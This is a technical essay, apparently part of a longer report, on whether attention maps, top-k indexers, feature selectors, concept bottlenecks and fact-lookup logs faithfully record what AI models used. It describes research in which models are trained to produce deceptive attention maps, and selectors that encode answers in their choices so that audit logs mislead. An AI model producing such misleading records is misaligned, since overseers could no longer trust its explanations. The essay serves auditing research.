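*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaces the patches with regions of similar color, which leaves about a dozen candidates per frame instead of 529. The agent selects a single region and passes the two coordinates of its center to the controller. It scored 910 in the race, against 889 for the patch agent under the same reduced training. The agent had learned to pick the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. Pinto and Tavares explain that the coordinates are enough because the controller doesn't need to identify the region if the selector always picks the same kind.

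Their Doom agent raises doubts about the older maps. It ignored the fireballs, watched only the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. Constant movement is a decent defense because the monsters aim at the player's current position. The agent's score was statistically indistinguishable from the patch agent's. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent may also have relied on rhythmic movement and ignored the fireball coordinates highlighted on its map. If so, the map showed information that the agent didn't use, like the encyclopedia article in the train example. They didn't test this, though it would be easy to feed the patch agent's controller false fireball coordinates and see whether it moves differently. A version of their agent with ten regions scored higher and seemed to react more to fireballs.

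An earlier design avoids using a selector that has already seen the whole scene. *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization* (Sahni and Isbell, 2021) describes an agent that sees only through a small movable window. The agent keeps an internal map built from earlier glimpses, predicts how the scene will change, and uses only that map to choose where to look next. Training rewards it for looking where its predictions are wrong. Its choices can't carry information about places it hasn't seen, so a log of the windows and their contents would be a complete record of what it saw. The log would not show which glimpses affected an action, and a single action may depend on many of them through the internal map.

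### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers had a similar argument about text. Many language systems of the 2010s processed a sentence with a recurrent network and used attention to combine the words, and papers often presented the attention weights as an explanation of the output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing it. For the same input, they could also often find very different weights that produced almost the same output.

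*Attention is not not Explanation* (Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, 2019) argues that the second result proves less than it seems to. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one input doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar outputs with different attention. This was harder than swapping the weights, and how well it worked depended on the task. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. That is fair when the goal is a plausible account of an output, but such an account isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know what caused the output.

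The most relevant experiment for auditing is in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), by Danish Pruthi and colleagues. They marked certain words as off limits, such as words that reveal gender when the model predicts a person's occupation from a biography, and added a penalty to the training objective for attention on those words. Attention on them fell sharply and accuracy barely changed, but the models still relied on them. People who saw the altered attention maps tended to believe that a biased model wasn't using gender.

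Recurrent models could avoid the penalty by moving the information to neighboring words and attending to those instead. Where the design ruled that out, the models made the vectors of the forbidden words larger, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect, as in the earlier example with the value of 10. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained the models to lower this attention, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading attention maps. But it does show that an attention map can stop being faithful with little loss of accuracy, and that a developer who penalizes a model for attending to sensitive words may get a better-looking map without changing the model's behavior.

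### After the first layer, a position no longer stands for its word

Most of today's language models are transformers, which stack dozens of attention layers. Before the first layer, the vector at each position represents only that token and its place in the text. The first layer adds information from earlier positions, and the second layer works with the resulting mixtures. For example, a retrieved page may contain the sentence "The deposit is not refundable." After the first layer, the vector at the final period can already contain information from the word "not". If layer 20 puts a large weight on the period, a map of its attention weights highlights the punctuation mark, even though the model is using the negation.

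Even an attention map from a deep layer can rule out some text as a source. In the usual design, a position can hold information only from its own token and earlier ones, so a weight on a period can't bring in text that comes after the period, though it could bring in almost anything that comes before.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies a toy transformer that adds two-digit numbers. The ordinary version spreads information about each digit across all positions, which makes even this simple computation very hard to follow. When the researchers retrained the model to use as few attention connections as possible, it solved the same problem through a small, readable set of connections.

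They did the same with larger models by giving each connection a gate that is either open or closed. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping prediction error within a set limit. A closed gate passes nothing, so a large value can't compensate for a tiny weight as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' models. GPT-2, a small model, kept 0.22% of its connections, and OLMo, with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Both predicted almost as well as before. Draye and colleagues then swapped parts of the models' internal activity between a normal prompt and an altered one to find which connections mattered. The retrained models needed up to 100 times fewer connections than the originals to account for 90% of their preference for the correct answer.

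This is good evidence that sparse attention is easier to trace, because it comes from interventions rather than from looking at attention maps. But the models handled only 64 and 512 tokens at a time, while an agent may have a hundred thousand or more in its context. An open connection also carries whatever mixture of information has built up at its source position.

### Top-k selection in recent models

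Several recent language models do select a small part of their context at each step, but to save computing power. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small component called the lightning indexer. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it computes a score:

I(t,s) = sum over heads j of w(t,j) × ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

Each head j is a separate scorer with its own query q and weight w, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer computes these values from the network's internal vectors rather than from the raw text. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. This excludes more than 98% of the tokens in a full context of 131,072, but none in a conversation shorter than 2,048 tokens.

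An auditor might like that the indexer is trained only to match the main model's attention, summed over its heads, and gets no direct signal from the prediction task. Pressure to encode answers in the selection (see the section on selectors and concept layers) can therefore reach the indexer only indirectly, through the attention it copies. But after a short warm-up, training compares the indexer with that attention only on the tokens the indexer has already selected, so wrongly leaving out a token doesn't directly produce a correction.

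Within one layer, the list of 2,048 selected positions is complete only in the sense that the contents of unselected positions add nothing to that layer's attention output. The list is not complete for the model as a whole. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that every layer makes its own selection for every token. A selected position may already contain information from 2,048 others, so two layers could in principle reach about 4.2 million positions, far more than the context holds. The indexer also scores every earlier token before selecting, so the selection depends on the tokens it leaves out.

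The full record would also be large. In a model with 60 layers, it would list 122,880 selected positions for each token, which would take about 260 kilobytes. A full context would take roughly 34 gigabytes.

#### Later designs

Designs from 2026 mostly reduce the computation needed for selection, and some make the selection harder to read. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets two neighboring layers share one selection, which halves the number of lists. It also reserves about half of the 2,048 places for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of their content.

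*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) selects whole blocks of text. Its groups of attention heads all select the first block and nearby blocks, but they differ in which distant blocks they select, so a faithful summary would have to report each group separately.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses neighboring tokens into single entries before the indexer selects among them. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that each entry covers 4 tokens in some layers and 128 in others. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, learned weights determine how much each token contributes to its entry. A selected entry therefore doesn't identify a single token, even before the mixing between layers. The 128-token layers attend to the entire compressed history without selecting from it, so no part of the context is reliably excluded.

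#### Has anyone tested the selection as a record?

Researchers have mostly compared the selection with other attention scores. *AttentionIndex* (2026), for example, measures faster methods by the share of the original indexer's choices that they recover. This measure is reasonable for engineers who want to save time without changing the output, but it can't show whether the original choices were faithful.

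Zan and colleagues come closest to testing the indexer's selection against a known right answer. They gave their model a prompt of about 6,000 tokens containing 78 nearly identical lines, each with a key and a code, and asked for one of the codes. At the layer they examined, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the correct line, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. Within the correct line, it was more likely to select the key and the code than the other tokens.

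The correct line stands out, but this is one prompt, and nobody altered a selected line to see whether the answer changed. The other lines make up a large part of the selection, partly because the model always selects 2,048 tokens, even when fewer would be enough. At the four layers compared, only 56% to 66% of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 that full attention would have weighted most heavily, yet the selection kept 95% to 98% of the total attention weight. Many of the selected tokens therefore received almost no weight.

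*LISA* (2026) includes pictures of the 256 tokens that its indexer selects in two examples. Most are recent, with some punctuation marks from further back. The paper calls these examples illustrative and leaves measurement on a larger sample to future work. The pictures also can't show what information the punctuation marks carried when the indexer selected them.

There seems to be no published experiment that changes selected and unselected passages and compares the effects on the model's answers. Researchers could run one with existing methods by ranking passages by how often the indexer selects them, deleting them one at a time, and comparing the ranking with how much each deletion lowers the probability of the model's answer, the measure Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. They would first need to add code that logs the indexer's selections. Zan and colleagues report that their efficient training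 and deployment code never produces an explicit map of the selected tokens, so they had to recompute it for their figures.

Some interpretability researchers, including a team at Anthropic, are building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Such a tool might reveal that the period in the deposit example carries information about the word "not", which an attention map can't show.

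## What accuracy training does to selectors and concept layers

In the race with a noise background, Tang and colleagues' agent seems to have chosen patches whose positions gave its controller the road's location. Researchers who build explanations for classifiers have studied the same problem directly, mostly with small networks that label images or table rows.

In the usual set-up, a selector network reads the whole input and picks a few features, such as pixels or lab values. A predictor network then receives only those features, with placeholders for the rest, and guesses the label. Training adjusts both networks together to raise one score:

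score = log-probability of the correct label − λ × number of selected features

The number λ sets the penalty for each selected feature. Ideally, the selected features are the ones that matter, so the list of them can serve as a short access record.

### One pixel that identifies a digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it pass only one pixel per image to the predictor. The predictor classified 96.0% of test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels.

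The brightness of one pixel can't separate ten digits that well, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. The selector received the whole image, so it could identify the digit and pick a position to represent it, and the predictor learned which digit each position stood for. One choice among 784 positions can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while specifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

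This is leakage, in which information reaches the output through the bottleneck in a form that the record's readable meaning doesn't show. The one-pixel record is complete in the narrow sense that the predictor received nothing else, but someone who read it literally would wrongly conclude that the model can recognize a 7 from one spot of ink.

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows that such codes can earn the highest training score. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and each extra feature lowers the score, then the highest-scoring pair of networks selects at most one feature per input. In the code that the proof constructs, the selector classifies the input itself and passes on a feature assigned to that class, and the predictor looks up the class from that feature. Selecting a second feature would lower the score without improving accuracy.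 Even an empty selection can stand for a class, and in one of their experiments a method did pass few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s. A similar result holds when the label is partly random, because each pattern of selected features can stand for its own set of label probabilities.

This requires no intent to hide anything. Pruthi and colleagues had to add a penalty to make their attention maps misleading, but here the ordinary objective is enough, because both networks improve the same score and a code is an easy way to improve it.

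### Features that decide which branch applies

Lemma 2 concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin measures injury to the heart. If the result is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the imaging or only the X-ray. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which one it receives, so troponin affects every prediction without appearing in any of the records.

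By the lemma, the best-scoring solution drops such features whenever each branch uses a distinct set of other features. Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 variables, where the sign of the last one decides which of two formulas produces the label. A faithful record would list that variable every time. Across three datasets, L2X listed it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE, a similar method that chooses how many features to select, in 38% to 47%. The lemma implies a rate of zero, and they attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a budget that allowed more features than needed.

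*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a variant in which the selector withholds the feature only part of the time. In one example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C and on iced drink sales when it is above. The selector can pass the temperature on cold days and withhold it on warm ones, so a missing temperature means "warm". The paper proves that such a system can omit the deciding feature at least as often as the most common branch occurs, without losing accuracy. With two equally likely branches, that is half the time. In the paper's experiments, INVASE identified the deciding variable in about 51% of cases, which is close to what the theory allows.

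### Repairs, and what each still assumes

A code works only if the predictor has learned it. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the features, where each feature is kept or dropped by a coin flip. The pattern of kept features then has no relation to the label, so there is no code to learn. If training goes well, EVAL-X estimates how likely each label is given only the values of the visible features. An older check trains a fresh predictor on the selector's own choices, but that predictor can learn the code too.

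REAL-X uses the same idea to train selectors. Its predictor learns from random subsets of features, and its selector then has to find features that help that predictor. The table shows accuracy on the digit images.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When EVAL-X classifies digits using only the pixels L2X selects, it is little more accurate than guessing among the ten digits. The exact figure is uncertain because EVAL-X was trained on images in which coin flips kept about 392 of the 784 pixels, so it almost never saw an image with only one pixel visible. The comparison also favors REAL-X, whose predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. The artificial data provide clearer evidence because the right answer is known, and there REAL-X included the deciding variable in its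 selection every time.

REAL-X doesn't remove the whole problem, because its selector still reads everything before choosing. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines a selector as free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. If changing the label or an unselected feature would change that probability, the selection reveals information about that label or feature.

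One test of this used ten binary features, few enough to compute the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit, so all of them leak.

This can happen even when the predictor has never learned a code. In an example with three coin flips, the label is the side that comes up most often. A predictor that sees only one coin should guess the side it shows, and if that coin is chosen at random, the guess will be right 75% of the time. But a selector that has seen all three coins can always show one that matches the majority, so the same predictor, following the same rule, is right every time. The record accurately shows the coin the predictor saw, but the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy came from the selector's choice of coin.

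This probably explains why Ellinson and colleagues rate REAL-X as free of leakage and Oosterhuis and colleagues don't. Ellinson's group tests whether the predictor can exploit the pattern of missing features, while Oosterhuis's group tests whether the choice of features carries any information at all. An auditor should prefer the second, stricter test, because slanted evidence is as misleading as coded evidence.

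#### SUWR

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), gives the selector only features that end up in the record. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the features already revealed to choose whether to stop and, if not, which feature to reveal next. It can't hide a feature again after revealing it. The selection therefore can't depend on the values of features that stay hidden, however training changes the networks. This is a property by design in the sense used earlier.

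The selector has to make its first choice without seeing any of the input, so that choice follows the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this apparently wasteful step is unavoidable in one simple case, when the selector may pick only one feature and every combination of feature values can occur. They conjecture that SUWR covers all leak-free ways of selecting features whenever every combination can occur.

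Closing the leak didn't reduce accuracy in their tests on new data. On the artificial datasets with a branching variable, SUWR always selected that variable and predicted better than the four leaky methods. Oosterhuis and colleagues think codes make it easier to overfit, meaning to learn patterns that hold only in the training data. On small images of clothing, SUWR correctly classified a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each, and the rest of the image can't have influenced that answer. The main drawback is that the selector has to run once per step, which could take a lot of computation with inputs much larger than these images.

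#### Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but replaces each hidden feature with a random value from the data instead of zero, so that the predictor can't easily distinguish real features from replaced ones. It identified the branching variable in a median of 100% of cases and took five seconds to train and run on the artificial data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

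The proof that the predictor can't exploit the pattern assumes that each feature is either fully shown or fully replaced, and that the replacements fit the visible features. In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, so a predictor could detect an implausible combination, such as a child's age with a pensioner's income. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, even when features were strongly correlated.

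Hide&Seek also blends real and random values. A feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unimportant, yet 40% of its value still goes into the blend the predictor receives. Because the selector reads the whole input first, the design doesn't rule out the slanted choices in the coin example.

### From features to files

None of these experiments involved an agent that opens files, so applying the lemmas to such an agent is an inference. Suppose one component of an insurer's agent reads every file in a claim and passes one to a second component, which approves or refuses the claim. The insurer trains both on whether the decision was right. By the logic of Lemma 1, the first component could encode the decision in its choice of file, with the policy document meaning "approve" and the photographs meaning "refuse". The second component's log would then show an approval based on the policy document.

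By the reasoning in Lemma 2, the log could omit a file that determines which rules apply. For example, if the first component reads the contract, finds that the customer is a business and passes on only the business terms, the log lists those terms but not the contract.

An agent that picks files by title and logs each one it opens largely avoids both problems, much as SUWR does. But the problems can return if the agent later shortens its log to the files it "relied on", or if it passes two of the files to a subagent whose log lists only those two.

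No one knows how often such codes form in large agents. The systems tested here were small, with at most a few hundred features. Lemma 1 also applies only when there are at least as many features as possible answers. A written report has far more possible versions than a folder has files, so the choice of one file can't encode it. An approve-or-refuse decision easily meets the condition because it has only two possible answers.

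A code also requires that the sending and receiving parts be trained on a shared score. A company that combines an existing retriever and language model without training either further has little reason to expect a code. Some developers do train search agents on whether the final answer is correct, as the section "Whether citations name the sources a model used" discusses.

### Named concepts as a bottleneck

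Unlike a selector, which limits how much information gets through, a concept bottleneck model limits what that information can mean. One network, the concept encoder, scores a fixed list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill". A second, usually much smaller network uses those scores to predict the label, such as the bird's species. The scores serve as the record, and a person who sees a wrong score can correct it and rerun the second network, which researchers call an intervention.

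Developers often train both networks jointly to minimize the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training leaves room for a code because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a "yes" or "no".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Joint training can push that information into the grade score. The score for "high grade" might be 0.91 when the cancer hasn't spread and 0.97 when it has. A doctor would read both as "yes" and see nothing wrong. Correcting the score to exactly 1 could then change the treatment for a reason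 unrelated to grade.

#### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues define two measures. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the label. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something, and I is mutual information, as before. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a score carries about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

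Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that one concept's score carries about another's:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both run from 0 to 1, and researchers average them over concepts. CTL is 0.5 if the label has an entropy of 1 bit, the true tumor grade carries 0.2 bits of information about it, and the model's score carries 0.7.

Accuracy can't replace these measures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D scenes that differed only in λ. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the label. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concept values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on those values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model's predictor depended on gradations in the scores that the true values don't contain.

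Parisini and colleagues also found that putting more weight on the concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. An incomplete concept list, scores with too many possible values and a final predictor that is too simple for the task all contribute to leakage. A model can avoid leakage if its two parts are trained separately and every concept score is rounded to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final predictor.

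Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage in four kinds of model on news articles, encyclopedia entries and bird photographs. The independent model trains its two parts separately, while the other three train them jointly. One of those three, f-CBM, is the paper's own design and adds a penalty on CTL and a more flexible final predictor. Each cell gives average CTL, then average ICL, which is scaled slightly differently than in the formula above.

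| Dataset | Independent | Label-free | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.028 / 0.005 | 0.212 / 0.050 | 0.244 / 0.059 | 0.005 / 0.006 |
| DBpedia | 0.027 / 0.004 | 0.383 / 0.162 | 0.448 / 0.191 | 0.003 / 0.002 |
| N24News | 0.027 / 0.004 | 0.388 / 0.130 | 0.377 / 0.136 | 0.005 / 0.005 |
| CUB birds | 0.032 / 0.012 | 0.063 / 0.025 | 0.029 / 0.007 | 0.026 / 0.006 |

The N24News task has four classes. If they are equally common, the label has 2 bits of entropy, so a CTL of 0.388 means that the average score carries about 0.78 bits more about the class than the true concept does. Separate training avoids most of this, but on AG News it reached only 86.6% accuracy, compared with about 91% for the joint models. (The independent model's figures for DBpedia and N24News agree on every metric, accuracy included, so one set may be a copying error.)

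The low scores for f-CBM are weaker evidence than they look, because training pushed down the same quantity that the table reports. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it could miss two concept scores that each reveal nothing about the label but determine it together, as two coin flips do when the label is whether they match. The results on N24News are more convincing. f-CBM was the only one of the four models that kept improving as Moreau and colleagues corrected more of its concepts, while CT-CBM got worse.

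### Whether a concept layer should leak

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are defined. Training requires each part of the concept layer to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, each part could contain the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

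One study measured how much the concept layer revealed about properties outside the concept list, beyond what the concepts reveal. In one set of artificial 3D scenes, the concept layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle. The angle was irrelevant to the task, so pressure for accuracy can't be the only cause of this leakage; networks also keep information because nothing makes them discard it.

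Their repair also requires that the true concept in turn predict the contents of its part of the layer. Any other information there makes that prediction worse, so training removes it. At its strictest setting, the repair reduced measured leakage in the artificial scenes to zero. On another set of images, where the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that only weakly predict it, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because almost all of the ordinary model's success had come from information not covered by any concept. On three sets of natural images, accuracy fell by only two to four points, but on one of these, CIFAR-10, measured leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

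Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that the models leak and disputes that this is always bad. Real concept lists are almost never complete, because experts can't foresee every concept that a task will need. A model that uses nothing beyond an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The paper therefore defines "benign leakage" by two conditions:

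- The layer keeps the information about the label that the concept list lacks.
- What each concept contributes sits in a known place, so that a person can correct it without destroying the rest.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that scores the model's predictions when every concept is set to its true value. In a test on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers in its concept layer reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a model without leakage. It detected the concepts about as well as the other model, and its accuracy rose with simulated human corrections. The five largest weights for each species were nearly the same in both models, although 500 small weights can still add up to a large effect.

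This is a strong case for anyone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but a much weaker one for an auditor, who needs to know what the output depended on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. It seems right that an incomplete list can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but wrong that it can't fully explain the model's prediction. The 22 scores fully determine the stricter model's output, even when it names the wrong species, while the leaky model's output also depends on 500 numbers that nobody can read.

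There is also evidence that leakage doesn't reliably make up for a missing concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used an artificial task, sorting robots into two types, and left some foot shapes out of training. A separate network could recover the shape of unfamiliar feet from one leaky design's concept layer with 99% accuracy, but the model's own predictor could make little use of that information. None of the leaky designs beat an ordinary network, even with every listed concept corrected. The paper didn't test models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional term, which might have done better.

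#### A test that needs no correct answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also found a simple way to detect reliance on leakage. They rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no and fed them back into its final step. Rounding doesn't change the answers a person would read, so a model that relies only on those answers should lose little accuracy. When automated tools had chosen or labeled the concepts, most models lost accuracy after rounding, about as much as when the researchers supplied the true values instead. For one standard model, supplying the true values cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

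The test could be useful for agents because some already contain a concept layer of this kind. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that typed decision models have the same structure. In these models, a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. Developers use them to decide whether an agent may take its next action. The questions might be whether an email requests a payment and whether the recipient is outside the company. The answers then form the record of why the agent was allowed to proceed.

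These models return a probability with each answer. If the rule uses the probabilities and someone trains the language model on whether the final decisions were right, leakage is possible, though nobody seems to have measured it in this setting. Rounding each answer to yes or no before passing it to a fixed rule would remove the values in between. Training could still change the answers themselves, so a developer would still have to compare a sample of them with the emails.

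## Language models trained to look facts up instead of memorizing them

The assistant in the train example cited an encyclopedia article for a travel time it already knew, and a log of lookups can mislead in the same way. An agent that looks up Napoleon's date of birth and repeats the result may already have known the date from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text.

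One solution is to keep facts out of the model's weights. If the weights don't contain Napoleon's birthday, a model that gives the right date either looked it up or guessed. Several groups have tried versions of this since 2025, mostly with small models.

### Leaving the facts out of the training loss

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues first marked the facts in the training text. GPT-4o marked 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on the best of those examples marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. The facts form a database of 54.6 million entries.

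Zhao and colleagues then insert a lookup before each marked fact. The model reads the words "Napoleon was born on", the query, the returned date, and finally the date as it stood in the original sentence. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = − sum over tokens t of m(t) × log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here m(t) is 0 for the returned value and 1 for the rest of the text, including the query. Without this mask, training would reward the model for predicting the date before seeing it, which would require memorizing it. Training still scores the second copy of the date, but the model can copy that one from the context, which is much easier than remembering it.

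At run time, the model writes the query itself. Ordinary software finds the most similar entry and inserts its value, and the model then continues writing. An auditor can therefore read the query, the value returned and the text the model wrote next.

The design also makes small models more accurate. On FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports, a model with 382 million parameters trained this way scored 31.9, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0 for Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters. On T-REx, where the model completes a factual statement, the design raised the score from 52.0 to 58.1.

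The published version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), changed "large memory" to "limited memory". The new name is more apt for auditing, because the log's usefulness depends on what is missing from the weights. According to the paper, a request for something outside the database causes a lookup failure that developers can detect, while an ordinary model with retrieval tends to answer from its weights instead.

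### A query that nobody can read

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed at that point in the text. To look up a fact, Co-LMLM produces a single marker token. Software compares the hidden state at the marker, 960 numbers in the larger model, with stored vectors for about 240 million snippets of Wikipedia. It inserts the closest snippet into the context, and the model restates it. The retrieved snippets are still readable because they are plain text, and they link to their source documents.

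Pretraining has to teach the model to produce useful hidden states. For each marked fact, a generator writes a question that the fact answers. Let f be the hidden state at the marker and q the hidden state at the end of the matching question. Training then raises

exp(f·q/τ) / sum over all questions k in the batch of exp(f·q(k)/τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. This pulls f toward its own question and away from the others. The mask on returned facts works as before.

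The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. The PopQA questions here are about obscure people and works, and the SimpleQA questions are deliberately difficult and have short answers. The readable-query model is an improved rebuild of Zhao and colleagues' design.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
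| Readable query | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is almost four times that of the older, readable-query model, but the hidden query doesn't account for the whole gap because the two models also differ in what they store. The readable-query model can store only facts that fit the entity-relation-value format, and its database has about 145 million entries.

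A fairer comparison is with LMLM-Asker, a variant that writes a plain-language question before each fact. Feldman and colleagues trained it on the same annotated text as a version of Co-LMLM that had also learned from web pages. LMLM-Asker scored 7.5 on SimpleQA and 43.2 on PopQA, while Co-LMLM scored 21.7 and 50.6. On TriviaQA and T-REx, LMLM-Asker did worse than an ordinary model with no lookups. Writing and encoding a question took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 2 for Co-LMLM's hidden state. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the search software, since LMLM-Asker's questions go through a separate, general-purpose encoder.

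A newer result suggests that readable requests don't have to reduce performance this much. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, inserted plain-text web queries and their results into the pretraining text. Their 400-million-parameter model matched Co-LMLM's average over eight question-answering tasks when it searched a similar collection, and did better with a commercial search engine. They forced a search at the start of each answer, so the results give little evidence about whether the model can recognize when to search. They also didn't design the training to keep facts out of the weights. The loss excludes the retrieved passages but covers all of the original text, so when a passage doesn't contain the fact that comes next, memorizing that fact lowers the loss.

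#### What an auditor loses

The search returns only a snippet, which the harness can log, so the record of what reached the model is as complete with a hidden query as with a written one. But the auditor can't see what information the query was meant to retrieve. Asked who directed *The Photo*, for example, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then facts about a photographic magazine. A written query would show whether the model's query was wrong or the search had returned the wrong entry for it. Feldman and colleagues had to infer from the results that the search had matched on the word "Photo". The missing query matters in practice because 32 of the 45 errors in a sample of 100 PopQA answers involved retrieving the wrong snippet.

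A hidden query could also contain the answer. A reader can see that the query (Napoleon, Birth Date) doesn't include the date, but a model that already knew the date could encode it in its hidden state and retrieve a snippet that confirms it. The lookup would then only justify an answer the model already had. Training the hidden state to match a question discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

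Pretraining puts little pressure on either design to develop the codes that selectors learned in the digit experiments, because the training text already contains the right value after each lookup and the model never learns from the results of its own searches. That would change if a developer later used reinforcement learning with live lookups.

### What remains when the lookups stop

The key evidence on completeness is a test in which Feldman and colleagues stopped Co-LMLM from producing the marker that starts a lookup. Its score fell from 46.5 to 13.5 on PopQA and from 21.2 to 0.7 on SimpleQA (last row of the table), so most of its correct answers on these tests depended on lookups.

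This doesn't show that the mask kept the facts out of the weights, because the ordinary model scored only 16.2 on PopQA even though it was free to memorize everything it read. A model this small learns few obscure facts either way, so the mask could make little difference on that test. T-REx is more informative. The ordinary model scored 46.3 on it and the blocked model 27.4. Of the models that also trained on web text, the ordinary one scored 18.6 on TriviaQA and the blocked one 9.2. On these two tests, masking cut what the model could answer from its weights by roughly 40% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller reduction on T-REx with their own design, which scored 38.5 without the database, compared with 52.0 for the ordinary model. They acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

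Some of the remaining correct answers are probably guesses, since a name can suggest a nationality. Others may come from facts that the annotation missed. An AI-assisted check of the opening passages of 25 Wikipedia articles found that the annotation had missed 19 of 723 facts. Even at that low rate, several million mentions across the corpus would have stayed in the training loss. A few of the generated questions also gave away facts, and Feldman and colleagues say this puts knowledge into the weights.

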